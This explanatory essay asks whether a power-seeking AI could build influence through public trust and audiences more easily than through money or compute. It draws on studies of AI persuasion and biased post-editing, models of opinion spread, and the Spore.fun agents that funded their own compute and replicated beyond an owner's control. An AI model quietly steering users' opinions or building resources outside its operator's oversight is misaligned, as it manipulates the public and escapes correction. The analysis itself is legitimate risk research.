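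Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't rank social influence against compute, money and human labor. It counts lobbying, steering political debate and helping particular candidates or companies as social influence. Carlsmith stresses that each resource has limits, and that an AI that seeks power won't necessarily get it. For example, an AI that wants to manufacture its own chips would need a factory costing billions of dollars. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reexamines Carlsmith's argument, still lists persuasion, scientific research, strategy and engineering among the tasks that could give an AI significant power.

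The 2025 study of persuasion costs reached a more skeptical conclusion, that chatbots did not yet threaten democracies much more than existing campaign methods did, mainly because few people will agree to talk to a political chatbot. In one test, 8,253 people saw an advert offering them $1 to talk to one, and only 73 sent at least two messages. The study's models were about as persuasive as a campaign video, and newer models have since outperformed expert human persuaders. But better arguments don't help with people who never start the conversation, so this objection still applies to an AI without an audience.

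### Is social capital the easier route to power?

An AI seeking power against its developer's wishes would have good reasons to start with trust. It wouldn't need a bank account, people would give it their trust voluntarily, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much it has gained. As an example of a problem that is easy to correct, Carlsmith describes a lab that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. There is no similar warning when users start relying on the AI more. The developer may see the change in its usage figures and take it as a sign of a good product.

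There are also good reasons to think social capital is the weaker resource. Trust takes time to build, and an AI usually reaches people through accounts that an operator or platform controls. Social capital also depends on human attention. A company can buy more chips to run more copies of a persona, but the persona's followers won't have more time to read what those copies write.

The first argument fits a widely used assistant that people rely on in private, because it already has users and nobody sees most of what they do with its advice. The second fits a public persona, which has to compete for followers and can lose its account. But even the assistant can influence only the decisions people bring to it, and its developer can retrain it. Trust therefore seems easier than money or compute for an AI to start acquiring unnoticed, but hard to keep without its operator's cooperation.

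### A small influence on a billion people

Suppose a billion people use the same model, and its advice raises each person's chance of choosing option A over option B by 0.1 percentage points. The model has very little influence over any one person, since only one in a thousand makes a different choice, but a million people in total switch to A.

If the model instead pushed each user towards A or B at random, the effects would almost entirely cancel out, and the typical net change would be only about 32 choices (0.001 times the square root of a billion). But a slight imbalance, with 51% of users pushed towards A and 49% towards B, would produce a net change of 20,000 choices.

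Outsiders would find this influence very hard to detect. If people were otherwise split evenly between A and B, an experiment would need nearly four million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment had 3,160 people in total. A company with a billion users could run a large enough experiment, but few others could.

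### Do the effects point the same way?

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, then used an automated classifier to score how strongly each text supported one side. The edits changed the opinions expressed, and models from different companies mostly changed them in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. If all the models share a bias, having rival models to choose from would not cancel it out.

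Asking a model for its opinion doesn't reliably reveal this bias. The correlation between models' stated opinions and the direction of their edits was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed positive views when asked directly, but their edits tended to turn posts against it. Some of the measured bias may come from style, since a model that makes every post more enthusiastic could appear to favor whatever the post is about.

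Models differ more when they give advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that, on public policy questions, Ministral, Qwen and GPT models amplified the view the user already leaned towards, Grok pulled users towards its own view, and Sonnet and Muse avoided reaching a verdict. In a divided country, amplifying everyone's existing views could leave average opinion unchanged while driving people further apart. Grok's effects would add up across users because it pulls them towards the same view. The pull towards a model's own view was strongest on moral questions and weakest on policy.

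An AI that flatters users with opposing views can still make their choices more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a mathematical model in which two users lean in opposite directions and an AI slants its advice towards each one's view. The advice still contains some information about the truth. Users who know how much the AI flatters them can discount the slant, so on average both move towards the truth and their choices converge. Users who underestimate the flattery converge less.

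An average effect of zero can also hide large effects on individuals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites research in which social media use was associated with better moods for some teenagers, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. An AI that made half its users trust doctors more and half trust them less would leave average trust unchanged, but it could still change outcomes for many patients.

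### Do the effects last and spread?

A temporary change in a million people's opinions affects an election only if it lasts until they vote. The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly faded, but an assistant that people consult every week could renew them. Those people could also pass their opinions on to others who never use the assistant.

Tsirtsis and colleagues model this second possibility. In each round, people average their original opinion with the opinions of the people they follow, but they see those opinions only after an AI has edited them. The AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" whose own opinion never changes. Let λ (lambda) be the weight people give their original opinion, and m the weight the AI's edit gives to what the writer meant. If everyone has the same λ, everyone uses the AI and connected people influence each other equally, then

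**long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))**

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one round of editing raises the support people express to 0.44. If m is 0.9, the long-run result depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

| Weight on original opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
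| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.59 |

In the last row, a small bias in editing turns a minority position into a majority one. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with the AI editing 60% of users' posts. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, and was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favored the minority.

The network and the editing biases were real, but the users' opinions and stubbornness were invented, so 8.9 is not an estimate for any actual site. People may also ignore posts that sound machine-written. Vocabulary may be the best real example of a small, shared effect that spreads. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites studies finding that language patterns typical of AI models have entered human speech and writing. But people may pick up a word more easily than a political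 opinion.

### One model or many?

Rival AIs can limit their total effect on people's beliefs if they make different mistakes. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from one another and from an AI that is regularly retrained on their beliefs. If one AI serves everyone and updates quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has already influenced, which can give even more weight to views that were overrepresented at first. If it updates faster than a certain speed, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves what people learn across different kinds of society.

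In the model, separate AIs for particular communities or topics do better, because a mistake in one doesn't automatically spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single AI makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. But the number of companies is a poor measure of this protection, because the AI models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from several companies and still mostly leaned the same way.

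Influence that nobody can redirect may change the world without giving anyone more power, but an operator can easily redirect a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that has Grok explain posts, using 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok backed up the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the difference came from a single instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

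The model would have a harder time than its operator using this influence for its own ends. Its copies could all push in the same direction, but they could not easily change direction together in response to events, whereas the operator can redirect them all by editing one line.

### From audience to money to compute and back

The three resources are most useful together, because an operator can use each to get more of another.

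| Step | What happens | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Audience to money | Followers subscribe, donate or buy something | The followers, and whoever controls the receiving account |
| Money to compute | The operator rents more chips | The operator and the owner of the chips |
| Compute to activity | More copies of the AI post and answer people | The operator and the platform |
| Activity to a larger audience | New people notice the AI and some follow it | The new followers |

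At the median rental price, Neuro-sama's estimated subscription income at the start of January 2026 would rent about 200 to 270 H100s for a month. That is probably more than a livestream needs, but far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading developers use to train models. It is unclear whether the extra compute would bring in more viewers. In the chatbot experiment, attention cost over 70 times as much as running the model, so an operator who wants a larger audience might do better to spend on advertising.

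Whether the loop grows depends on how much each new follower costs and brings in. According to Shopify, a click on a Facebook advert aimed at Americans costs $1.09 on average. If one in ten people who click becomes a follower, each follower costs $10.90. If each follower then brings in $0.50 a month for a year, the operator gets back $6, or 55 cents for every dollar spent, and the loop soon runs out of money. But if every paid follower also persuades one friend to follow for free, the operator gets back $1.10 for every dollar and the loop grows. Followers who recruit others can therefore matter more to the AI than extra chips.

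Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing workers with AI will use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which will make them richer still. Voters and politicians could still refuse to go along, but they might be getting their information from the same companies' products.

Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024, tried to have AI agents turn an audience into money and compute without an operator. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, posted on X to attract buyers and used the proceeds to rent its own compute. The agents ran inside protected hardware that was meant to stop even the hardware's owner from interfering. An agent whose token reached a total paper value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings, and one that failed to do so in time had to delete itself.

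The original agent produced 13 recorded descendants over four generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it could spend all of that, it could rent one H100 for almost four years at the November 2026 median price. Its audience may have been less loyal than this suggests, since many buyers of such tokens are speculators.

The experiment still depended on people. Traders used bots to buy up new tokens the moment they appeared, which wiped out one generation, and the developers had to rewrite the launch process twice. The agents could pay for compute without asking an operator, but they needed people to buy their tokens and X to leave their accounts open.
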